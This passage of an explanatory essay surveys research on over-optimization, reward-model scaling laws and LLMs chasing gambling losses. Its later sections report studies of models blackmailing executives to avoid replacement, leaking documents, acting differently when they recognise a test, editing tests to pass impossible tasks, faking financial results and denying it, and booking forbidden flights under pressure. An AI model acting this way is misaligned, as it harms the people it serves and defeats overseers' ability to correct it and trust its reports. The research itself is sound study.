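where R is the gain in the gold score and d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. More precisely, d is the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the *KL divergence*. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain changes like this:

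| Distance moved (d) | Gain in true score (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

Training past the peak wastes effort and eventually makes the answers worse than they were at the start. But the formula only summarizes experiments, so it may be wrong for much larger distances.

Larger language models did better overall, but they over-optimized about as much as smaller ones. Their gold scores peaked at similar distances from their original answers, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. In these experiments, the damage therefore came from optimizing harder against the proxy rather than from using a larger model. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its original answers did not measurably improve the gold score it could reach at a given distance.

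Removing the reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices and found that the same formula fitted well. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but very slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model as the judge. The highest true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of this rule, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴). The pattern held even when about a third of the comparisons were labeled incorrectly.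 The paper's theory also implies that developers should increase optimization only in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their mathematics suggests why the true score falls instead of levelling off. If a reward model always gave the best possible estimate of an answer's true value, allowing for everything it had not learned, the expected true score would equal the expected proxy score, and optimizing harder could not lower it. Real reward models overrate some answers, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them. Optimizing harder against the same flawed proxy therefore eventually makes the result worse, and the remedy is to improve the proxy or optimize less.

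### Can an agent be too capable for its goal?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it probably won't do much harm, because it would struggle to write a change that its employer would accept. But a very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests might loosen the safety limits that trigger most shutdowns, then change the simulator so that the software still passes. This would reduce small outages but greatly increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and language models do something similar when they cheat on impossible coding tasks.

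The company could correct either of these faults after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe goal must contain at least this much information about what people want:

D / a

Here a is the average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the required standard exceeds what the agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated goal. If the standard is 0.5 and an unrelated goal would achieve about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

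That is only about 290 megabytes, which would be easy to store. But D grows as good outcomes become rarer, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying even one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes. The goal would also have to cover millions or billions of alternatives, because most would turn out to be impossible.

The proof makes the strong assumption that an agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences are more predictable than that, since someone who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday will usually want to avoid one on Tuesday. A second version allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, but still assumes that the groups are unrelated. The result therefore shows how capability could turn a harmless flaw into a disaster, but not that this will happen with real AI systems.

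Marklund and colleagues also prove that a goal containing very little information can lead to better results than acting without any information, if the designer chooses the goal well and limits optimization by the right amount. This matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. But limiting optimization also limits how useful the agent can be, so Marklund and colleagues suggest looking for ways for agents to keep learning about people's preferences as they work.

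### Goals with an upper limit

A designer might instead give an agent a goal that it can fully achieve, such as keeping a room at a comfortable temperature. Once the room is warm enough, the agent has no reason to add more heat. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could follow goals like this for 100 steps.

In one task, a model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100 while they drifted at random. At each step it chose how much to add to each and saw its rewards, which were lower when a quantity was too far above or below the target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps and then kept increasing the second quantity until it was more than 200 above the target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts and finished almost 11,000 above, even though it could have stopped the rise at any time by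 adding nothing.

Another task had no upper limit, but each extra unit of a quantity was worth less than the one before, so the best plan was to keep the two quantities roughly equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this at first, but from step 11 of one run it put all ten units available at each step into the first quantity and finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. Both models usually succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near a target.

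*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a research summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models usually did not recover once they started to fail. Telling them to balance the two quantities helped a lot, but some runs still failed.

Although the researchers compare these models to runaway optimizers, the models' actions worked against the goals in their instructions. An agent that was good at maximizing the rewards in these tasks would have stayed near the targets or kept the quantities balanced.

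It is less clear that a more capable model would do better, because nobody knows what caused the drift. The models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions, in which case paying more attention to the instructions might help. Training may also have taught them to treat more as usually better, and a more capable model with that habit could pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The study gives examples of failures but no overall failure rates, and newer models have long since replaced the two it tested. The study does show that a short test can miss this kind of failure, since GPT-4o mini made dozens of sensible choices before it began to drift.

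## Do language models chase losses?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people gambling to win back their losses, so they might have picked up the habit. In experiments, some small models keep betting until they are broke. Another model put most of its money into a failing division when it was told to play an executive who had supported that division for decades. But when models face a simple choice, they usually treat gains and losses more evenly than people do, and the newest models mostly choose the option with the highest expected value.

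### A losing slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the expected result for each dollar bet was

0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10

The models could stop at any point. Every bet lost 10% on average, so not playing at all would have maximized their expected money.

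Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed bet of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own stake each round, from $5 to $100. Both kinds of game used 32 prompts. Some prompts included the odds, some included an instruction to maximize reward, and some an instruction for the model to set itself a target.

| Share of games ending in bankruptcy | $10 stakes | Self-chosen stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
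| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because a player who bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets to go broke, while one who can bet $100 may lose everything at once. When Gemini chose its own stakes, about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

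The models also bet a larger share of their remaining money after a loss. When they chose their own stakes, the share rose by an average of 58%. For example, a player who had just lost $20 out of $100 would next bet about $25 of the remaining $80. Some of this rise is automatic, because the same stake is a larger share of a smaller balance. Even with stakes fixed at $10, the share rose by 10%. The average is also inflated because it counts any fall in the share as zero. The models bet a 28% larger share after a win too, so losses were not the only thing that led them to bet more.

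### Choosing again after a loss

Lee and colleagues then tested which part of the freedom to choose did the damage. They gave LLaMA-3.1-8B four versions of the game:

| Who sets the stake | Average bet | Average rounds | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | $67.80 | 1.0 | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | $36.60 | 1.9 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | $30.90 | 15.9 | 85% |
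| The model, every round, up to $100 | $31.10 | 15.1 | 80% |

LLaMA bet a total of about $70 per game in the first two versions and nearly $500 in the last two, estimated by multiplying its average bet by the number of rounds. At an expected loss of ten cents per dollar, that is about $7 compared with nearly $50. LLaMA therefore went broke mainly because it kept playing. Its bets were smaller, whereas Nick Leeson kept increasing his. LLaMA always bet again after its first loss when it could change its stake, but only 45% of the time when it had to keep the stake it had chosen at the start.

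The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, whose bankruptcy rate rose from 1% with a fixed stake to 15% when it could choose its stake each round. Three of the closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, also went bankrupt more often when they could bet any amount up to a limit than when they had to bet the limit every time. The average difference ranged from 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the limit. This is partly because some models often declined to play when the fixed stake was large. GPT-4o-mini refused to start 64% of the games with a $70 stake. But Gemini-2.5-Flash played every game at that limit, and its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% to 62% when it could bet less.

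### Targets and instructions

Setting a target also made models gamble more. Lee and colleagues tested this with another game, where models could stop or choose one of three gambles that all lost money on average. For the two open models, the gambles ranged from a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake to a 10% chance of nine times the stake. When the prompt told models to set a target, the overall bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%, and models chose the riskiest gamble more often. The increase in bankruptcy came almost entirely from the closed models.

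Some extra gambling makes sense for a player with a threshold goal, like the traveller's bus fare. But the models invented these targets themselves, and nothing else in the game depended on them. A target should at least give a player a stopping point, yet models often raised theirs during play. By a strict count, they did so in 25% to 37% of games when the prompt asked for a target, and almost never when it didn't. All four closed models sometimes raised a target they had already reached.

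Models still went bankrupt when they were told the odds. LLaMA went bankrupt in 79% of the games in which it chose its own stakes and the prompt gave both the 30% chance of winning and the threefold payout. Across four models, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower with prompts that gave both figures than with other prompts that had the same number of added instructions.

Lee and colleagues had more success with a more direct instruction, which told models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximize expected value. When models could choose any stake up to $70, this instruction reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt, with or without it. Telling models only to maximize their final balance did not have this effect,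 so some of them apparently did not infer that maximizing the balance meant not playing.

Many of the bets were therefore self-defeating. When the prompt stated the odds and told the model to maximize its money, multiplying 0.3 by 3 was enough to show that each dollar bet would return 90 cents on average, so the model should have stopped. Games without stated odds or a stated goal are harder to judge. A few small bets could be a reasonable way to learn how the machine pays, or the model may have inferred that it was expected to play.

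### Staw's task with a language model

Barkett and colleagues gave Barry Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Staw's students had given the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, but o4-mini gave the least in that case. It put $4.65 million of the $20 million into its own failing choice, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice. Divisions that had done well got about $14 million. In another experiment, the model advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it never supported the plan in 500 trials.

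This looks more sensible than what the students did, but Armstrong and colleagues objected that the case materials do not show which division is the better investment, and that objection applies here too.

The results were very different when two AI agents discussed the decision before making it. Agents of equal rank escalated their commitment to the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was a vice-president with sole authority and the other an assistant. However, some of the paper's figures for this experiment are inconsistent. It reports that one of the two divisions received an average of 46.2% of the money under the hierarchy, 99.2% among equals and 48.7% overall. Since the groups were almost the same size, the overall average should be about 73%. The first two figures are identical to the escalation rates, so someone may have copied them into the wrong column.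 The difference between equals and hierarchies may be real, but it needs to be replicated.

In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The value of the character's stock options depended on that division, and their job and reputation were at risk. They were also getting divorced and paying for a child's college. The model had $50 million to divide and put an average of 68.95% into the failing division.

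Barkett and colleagues compared this figure with an even split, not with what the model would have done without the personal details. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the pressures mattered. The choice also may not have been a mistake. An executive whose stock options depend on a failing division may gain by supporting it at the company's expense, much as the owners of a failing bank can gain from a bad bet.

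### Inherited bias or playing a part?

Models may have learned human biases from their training text, in which case the biases should appear even when the prompt is neutral. Alternatively, models may be complying with prompts that describe a biased person. In the plain version of Staw's task, o4-mini did not behave like the students, which is evidence against the first explanation. The result with the vice-president fits the second explanation better, especially as the prompt encouraged the model to think about sunk costs and its reputation.

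Tests based on prospect theory also give inheritance only limited support. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) estimated how heavily nine models weigh losses relative to equal gains by offering them choices between a certain amount and an even gamble. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with just under 2 for people. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Marks and Vollberg also gave two of the models a version about share prices, and these models chose the better option at least 99% of the time in most conditions.

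Other estimates are similar. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a weight of 1.54 for a Qwen model, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds weights close to 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. But the estimates depend on the method. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that if every option is a loss, we cannot use a model's choices to separate its loss aversion from how decisively it chooses.

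Even a weight of exactly 1 would not rule out chasing losses, because loss aversion did not lead the card player to bet on winning back $50. In Marks and Vollberg's study, the models chose between stated amounts and there was no falling balance, so the study is better evidence about loss aversion than about chasing.

There is also some evidence that models inherit human biases. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including loss aversion and escalation of commitment, and found each bias in at least some models. More capable models were not clearly less biased. But on average the models showed the reverse of the *disposition effect*, investors' tendency to keep shares that have fallen and sell those that have risen.

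Prompts can change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) asked GPT-4o whether it would accept coin tosses that could win $6 or lose an amount that varied from toss to toss. Without any other information, it weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. When it was first given the abstract of a review that put the figure for people at 1.96, its figure rose to 1.79. With an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, its figure was 1.04. Qwen2.5-72B's figure moved in the same direction, but only between 1.05 and 1.17.

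The prompt limited the models to the information in the abstract, so they had some reason to copy the people the abstract described. But they did not judge the evidence carefully, since in another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, a made-up study of 43 people influenced them about as much as one of 10,583. The two explanations also overlap, because a model can imitate a loss-averse person only if it has learned how such people behave.

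In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich or a poor person. It played an average of 37.4 rounds, out of a possible 50, as a poor person with $50, but only 1.1 as a rich person with $10,000. Dubedy argues that this matches prospect theory, with the poor player taking risks like someone facing a loss. However, the prompt told the poor player to take calculated risks and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk, so the model may simply have followed these instructions. Swapping them would help separate the two explanations. The poor player's estimate of the risk also hardly changed from round to round, which suggests the role affected the model more than its losses did.

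Compliance does not fully explain Lee and colleagues' results. Their basic prompt did not describe a reckless person, although the casino setting may suggest one. They also showed the closed models an example game in which the player either raised the stakes or stayed cautious, and the riskier example clearly increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. It is also not obvious why playing a part would make LLaMA so much more likely to go bankrupt when it could change its stake. Some of these models may be bad at working out what to do, which would explain why telling them helped.

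Lee and colleagues also measured how the two open models' internal activity differed between unusually bold and unusually cautious bets. Adding this difference to a model's activity, a technique called *steering*, made the model bet a larger share of its money, and removing it had the opposite effect. The pattern therefore influences how much the model bets, but the model could have learned it from human gambling stories or from some other part of training.

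### What newer models do

All six models in the gambling study were small or old by late 2026, and Lee and colleagues left frontier models to future work. A November 2026 study by Mikaelson and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about newer models. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using both plain gambles and realistic stories. In six of the families, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more consistently.

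The older models usually got the arithmetic right but often let details of the story outweigh it. When they chose the option that was worse on average, all of them except GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in at least 93% of replies, and they rarely got it wrong. Newer models were more likely to ignore the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

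A model that always maximized expected value would leave Lee and colleagues' slot machine immediately if it knew the odds. It would also keep playing the 51% double-or-nothing game. But the leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but when they were worth $10 million, it would accept about 8% less in exchange for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure rose from about 5% to 15%. Each choice was separate, and most were between larger and smaller gains, so a frontier model might still behave differently after a long run of losses.

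Ignoring the story can also be a mistake. In one version of a scenario from Mikaelson and colleagues, the model managed a teachers' pension fund and could choose between a certain return of 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 calculated that the risky option would return 7% on average, but chose the safe one. It explained that the fund had promised fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Paying fixed pensions is close to a threshold goal, and if 6% is enough to pay them, the fund has good reason to avoid the gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to expected value in the other scenarios but, like Opus 5, were cautious in this one.

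## What do language models do when threatened or given an impossible task?

When a language model faces replacement or cannot finish a task honestly, it sometimes resorts to blackmail, fraud or cheating. In most experiments this harms other people or the task, but may still serve whatever goal the model has. A few models have hurt their own chances, for example by giving away a secret they could have used as leverage, or by playing a game worse when they were in danger of losing.

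### Emotion patterns inside Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal patterns linked to emotions. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and identified the pattern characteristic of each word.

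The patterns respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user told the model how much of the painkiller Tylenol they had taken and asked for advice. As researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels, changing only the number in the message, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

The researchers used steering, the technique that made small models bet more of their money, to test whether the patterns affect what the model does. For example, adding the pattern for a pleasant emotion while the model read about a task it could choose made it more likely to choose that task.

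This does not show that the model feels anything, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the patterns represent concepts of emotions rather than working emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Claude's patterns only make some outputs more likely, as anything else in the prompt might. Anthropic also found that they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is writing, such as a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. The patterns can still change the model's behaviour, whether or not we call them emotions.

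### Blackmail under threat of replacement

The researchers steered Claude in a test that Anthropic introduced in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will soon replace it with another AI. The 2025 version also implied that honest appeals would fail, which left the model little choice but to accept replacement or try blackmail.

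An early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of test runs. In one run, the "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left. According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to zero. The version Anthropic released rarely uses blackmail in this test.

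Blackmail harms the executive and interferes with the company's choice of AI. But it could keep the model running, and an AI that expects to be replaced may have little to lose, so blackmail is not obviously self-defeating.

But in another version of the 2025 test, Anthropic gave the models no particular goal, and the emails said the new AI would have the same priorities and do the job better. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, compared with 96% when it had a goal that the new AI would oppose. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero.

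If Opus 4 wanted only what the company wanted, blackmail was a mistake, because it would have blocked a better replacement. But Opus 4 may have wanted to survive for its own sake, or may not have believed the emails. Some models wrote that nobody could verify the new AI's priorities, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical.

### Throwing away leverage

Moderate steering with "anger" led to more blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair. Anthropic points out that this destroyed the model's own leverage. The model had in effect carried out its threat before the executive could comply, so the executive had nothing left to protect by giving in. The disclosure hurt the executive more than a private threat would have, and it was also self-defeating if the model wanted to avoid replacement.

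A model can also expose the secret as part of a deliberate plan. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the employees about the affair without any steering. It reasoned that the executive might lose his credibility or his job over the scandal, and that this might prevent the shutdown. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed the executive's wife to create a crisis that would distract him. Neither plan was very promising, since the scenario implied that any successor would also replace the AI, but both models acted for a reason rather than lashing out.

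The anger result also comes from unusually strong steering, which can disrupt a model's reasoning in general, so an unsteered model under pressure might never behave this way. Not all unpleasant emotions make a model more likely to cause harm. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the "nervous" pattern, the model used blackmail more often, perhaps because it hesitated less.

### Models that recognize the test

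The threat mattered in the 2025 study. None of the 16 models used blackmail in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. When the threat and the conflict were both present, blackmail rates ranged from about zero for Llama 4 Maverick to 96% for Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models also behaved harmfully when their survival was not threatened. In another test, Anthropic assured them that nobody would replace or restrict them, but gave them a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy. Every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival that shared its goal, at rates from 4% to 100% of runs. The leaks harmed the company but may have advanced the goal in the model's instructions.

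The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in two Claude models, so the rates do not predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. When the researchers told Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test before acting, it classified the situation as real in 21% of 500 runs and as a test in 65%. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real, compared with 6.5% of those it classified as a test.

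This might mean that tests make models look safer than they are. But the researchers did not control which conclusion Opus 4 reached, and its stated conclusion may not have determined its behaviour. In some runs, the model might already have been inclined to take the story seriously, which could have led it both to call the story real and to commit blackmail.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. Anthropic found that training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but rewriting the examples to include reasoning about the model's values reduced it to 3%.

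Models may also have behaved better because they recognized the test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the safety report for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for its blackmail scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that newer models from several developers still misbehave in other simulated scenarios.

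### Cheating on impossible tasks

Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that it could not complete legitimately. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow. The model then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that worked only for such lists.

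The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more often, and steering it towards calm made it cheat less. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the model's reasoning included outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, it sometimes cheated while its reasoning read as composed and methodical, so checking the text for signs of panic would have missed those cases.

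This leaves the user with a function that does not work in general. But it does not undermine the model's goal if that goal is only to get the tests to pass, as it was for the software agent that deleted failing tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how common such cheating is by changing tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that reports whether a number is prime, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating, such as by editing the test or adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 7.

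GPT-5 cheated on 54% of realistic software tasks with contradictory tests and on 76% of tasks where the researchers changed a single expected answer. It cheated on only 2.9% of simpler programming problems with a changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

### What happens before a model cheats

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for warning signs inside three open models. They had the models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, were going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the researchers told the models to avoid emotional words. They then took the difference between a model's average internal activity for the two kinds of story and called it "task badness".

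On impossible tasks, this pattern grew stronger in Qwen3.6-27B over the ten turns before the model cheated and weakened sharply afterwards. But cheating did not begin at a fixed level. In 73% of the runs where Qwen did not cheat, the pattern at some point became as strong as it typically was when Qwen cheated.

The researchers then subtracted different amounts of the pattern while Qwen worked on an impossible task that it normally cheated on 97% of the time. They measured the amounts as a fraction of the overall size of the model's internal activity. In runs where Qwen did not cheat, they also checked how often it pointed out the contradictory tests after a failed attempt.

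| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At 0.25, Qwen still understood that the tests were impossible, but it usually kept submitting honest attempts until it had none left. At 0.5 it stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that the test had failed. These false reports are self-defeating even for a model whose only goal is to pass the tests, because it can't correct a failure it doesn't notice. Its developers might also see that it never cheats and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

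Subtracting a pattern for desperation reduced cheating less, to 64%. Subtracting even a pattern for nostalgia reduced it to 83%, so part of the effect may not be specific to failure. The natural rise before Qwen cheated was about a tenth as large as the amounts that substantially reduced cheating when subtracted, which suggests that pressure of this kind explains only some of the cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating, although subtracting it still reduced cheating.

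### Giving models a way to stop

The best response to an impossible task is to stop and report the problem. Zhong and colleagues told models to do this if they found a faulty test, but their program kept prompting the models to try again. When the researchers let models end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

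The OpenAI models therefore seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no accepted way to fail. Unlike the owners of a failing bank, who may have to be paid to stop gambling, these models needed only the option to give up. The option also helps the user, who learns that a test is wrong instead of receiving faulty software that appears to work. A model might give up on tasks it could have completed, but Zhong and colleagues found that the option reduced performance on ordinary tasks relatively little.

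On the simpler problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 also cheated less when the instructions told them to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to force their code to pass. These instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%.

Letting the models try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate across all of them from 33% to 38%. It also raised their success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, so limiting attempts to reduce cheating would also reduce success on those tasks.

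### Faking a company's profits

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) tested what models do when reporting bad news could get them dismissed. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, managed a fictional company's finances. Each model read the company's records, calculated its profit or loss for each of five years, and reported to the board. According to the prompt, the company would dismiss the model after consecutive losses, and the model's work might not be fully monitored. Each model completed the five-year task five times, for 20 runs in total.

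| Year | True result | Runs with a faked profit | Runs with overwritten records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 | 9 |

The models reported both profitable years correctly every time, so they could do the calculation. When Lu and colleagues later asked about the false reports, three of the four models denied changing the records, even when the researchers showed them evidence.

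The company bears most of the harm. Its board no longer knows that the company is losing money, and if the original records are gone, it may not be able to find out. If the model's goal is to keep its job, a false report could work for a while, as false accounts did for Nick Leeson. But the company could also fail because the board didn't know there was a problem to fix, and the model would then lose its job anyway.

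With only five runs per model, the differences between models mean little. Comparing good years with bad ones also does not isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal, because a model might fake a profit in a bad year simply to please the board.

### Hidden motives or role-play?

Lu and colleagues also tested 20 models on 1,000 short scenarios. In one, an AI that allocates medical resources learns that a more efficient competitor has arrived. It can secretly alter the competitor's test results or behave honestly and risk being shut down.

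The prompt told each model to write two thoughts and make a choice in each. Users would see the "superficial thought", while the "inner thought" would stay hidden and guide the model's real actions. The results varied enormously, as these six models show:

| Model | Harmful choice in "superficial thought" | Harmful choice in "inner thought" | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
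| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Lu and colleagues asked models for a public thought and a secret one, and concluded that many models hide dangerous intentions behind harmless answers. But the models may have been writing a character with something to hide, since the prompt all but requests one. Qwen3-30B Thinking made the harmful choice much more often in the public thought than in the secret one. This is hard to explain if the prompt uncovers a hidden wish to survive, and makes more sense if the model was just trying to write two contrasting answers.

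The results for single thoughts also support this interpretation. When Lu and colleagues asked three small models for only one thought, the models made the harmful choice 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 14% to 46% in their inner thoughts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge there is no agreed way to discover a model's real thoughts.

If the models were role-playing, the rates would be a poor guide to what they do under other prompts, though a model that plays a ruthless character while controlling real accounts can still do real damage. The scenarios also can't show much about whether models defeat their own goals, because Lu and colleagues designed each harmful choice to save the AI at someone else's expense.

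### Breaking rules to finish the job

Pressure can also build without any threat to the model. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking several alternatives, it decided to book a flight as an exception. When the researchers removed the urgency from the same task, the agent explained that no permitted route was available and stopped.

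Across Jiang and Tang's tests, GPT-4o followed 71% of the rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, but its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. They counted a task as successful if the agent reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or if it gave a well-explained refusal when no permitted solution existed. GPT-4o therefore became better at achieving its goal at the expense of whoever the rules were meant to protect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures under high pressure, with rule-following falling from 69% to 47% and success from 66% to 59%.

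Asking GPT-4o to check its own plans for violations did not help. Its rule-following fell slightly more under pressure than without the check, and it wrote more elaborate justifications. Isolating the part of the system that made plans from failed searches and urgent messages worked better, especially for Gemini, whose decline in rule-following shrank from 22 percentage points to 13.

### Simulated danger

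In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive, but did not tell them to survive. In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with very little energy and no food in sight. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. In these attacks, the victim loses everything and the attacker gains some time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, so each condition may have had only six trials, in which case GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

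In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross deadly poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami present the refusals as models abandoning a task to save themselves. But the agents that always obeyed got only about half as far through the poison as on the safe path, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, the user lost nothing when GPT-4o refused, and entering the poison was self-defeating for an agent trying to complete the task.

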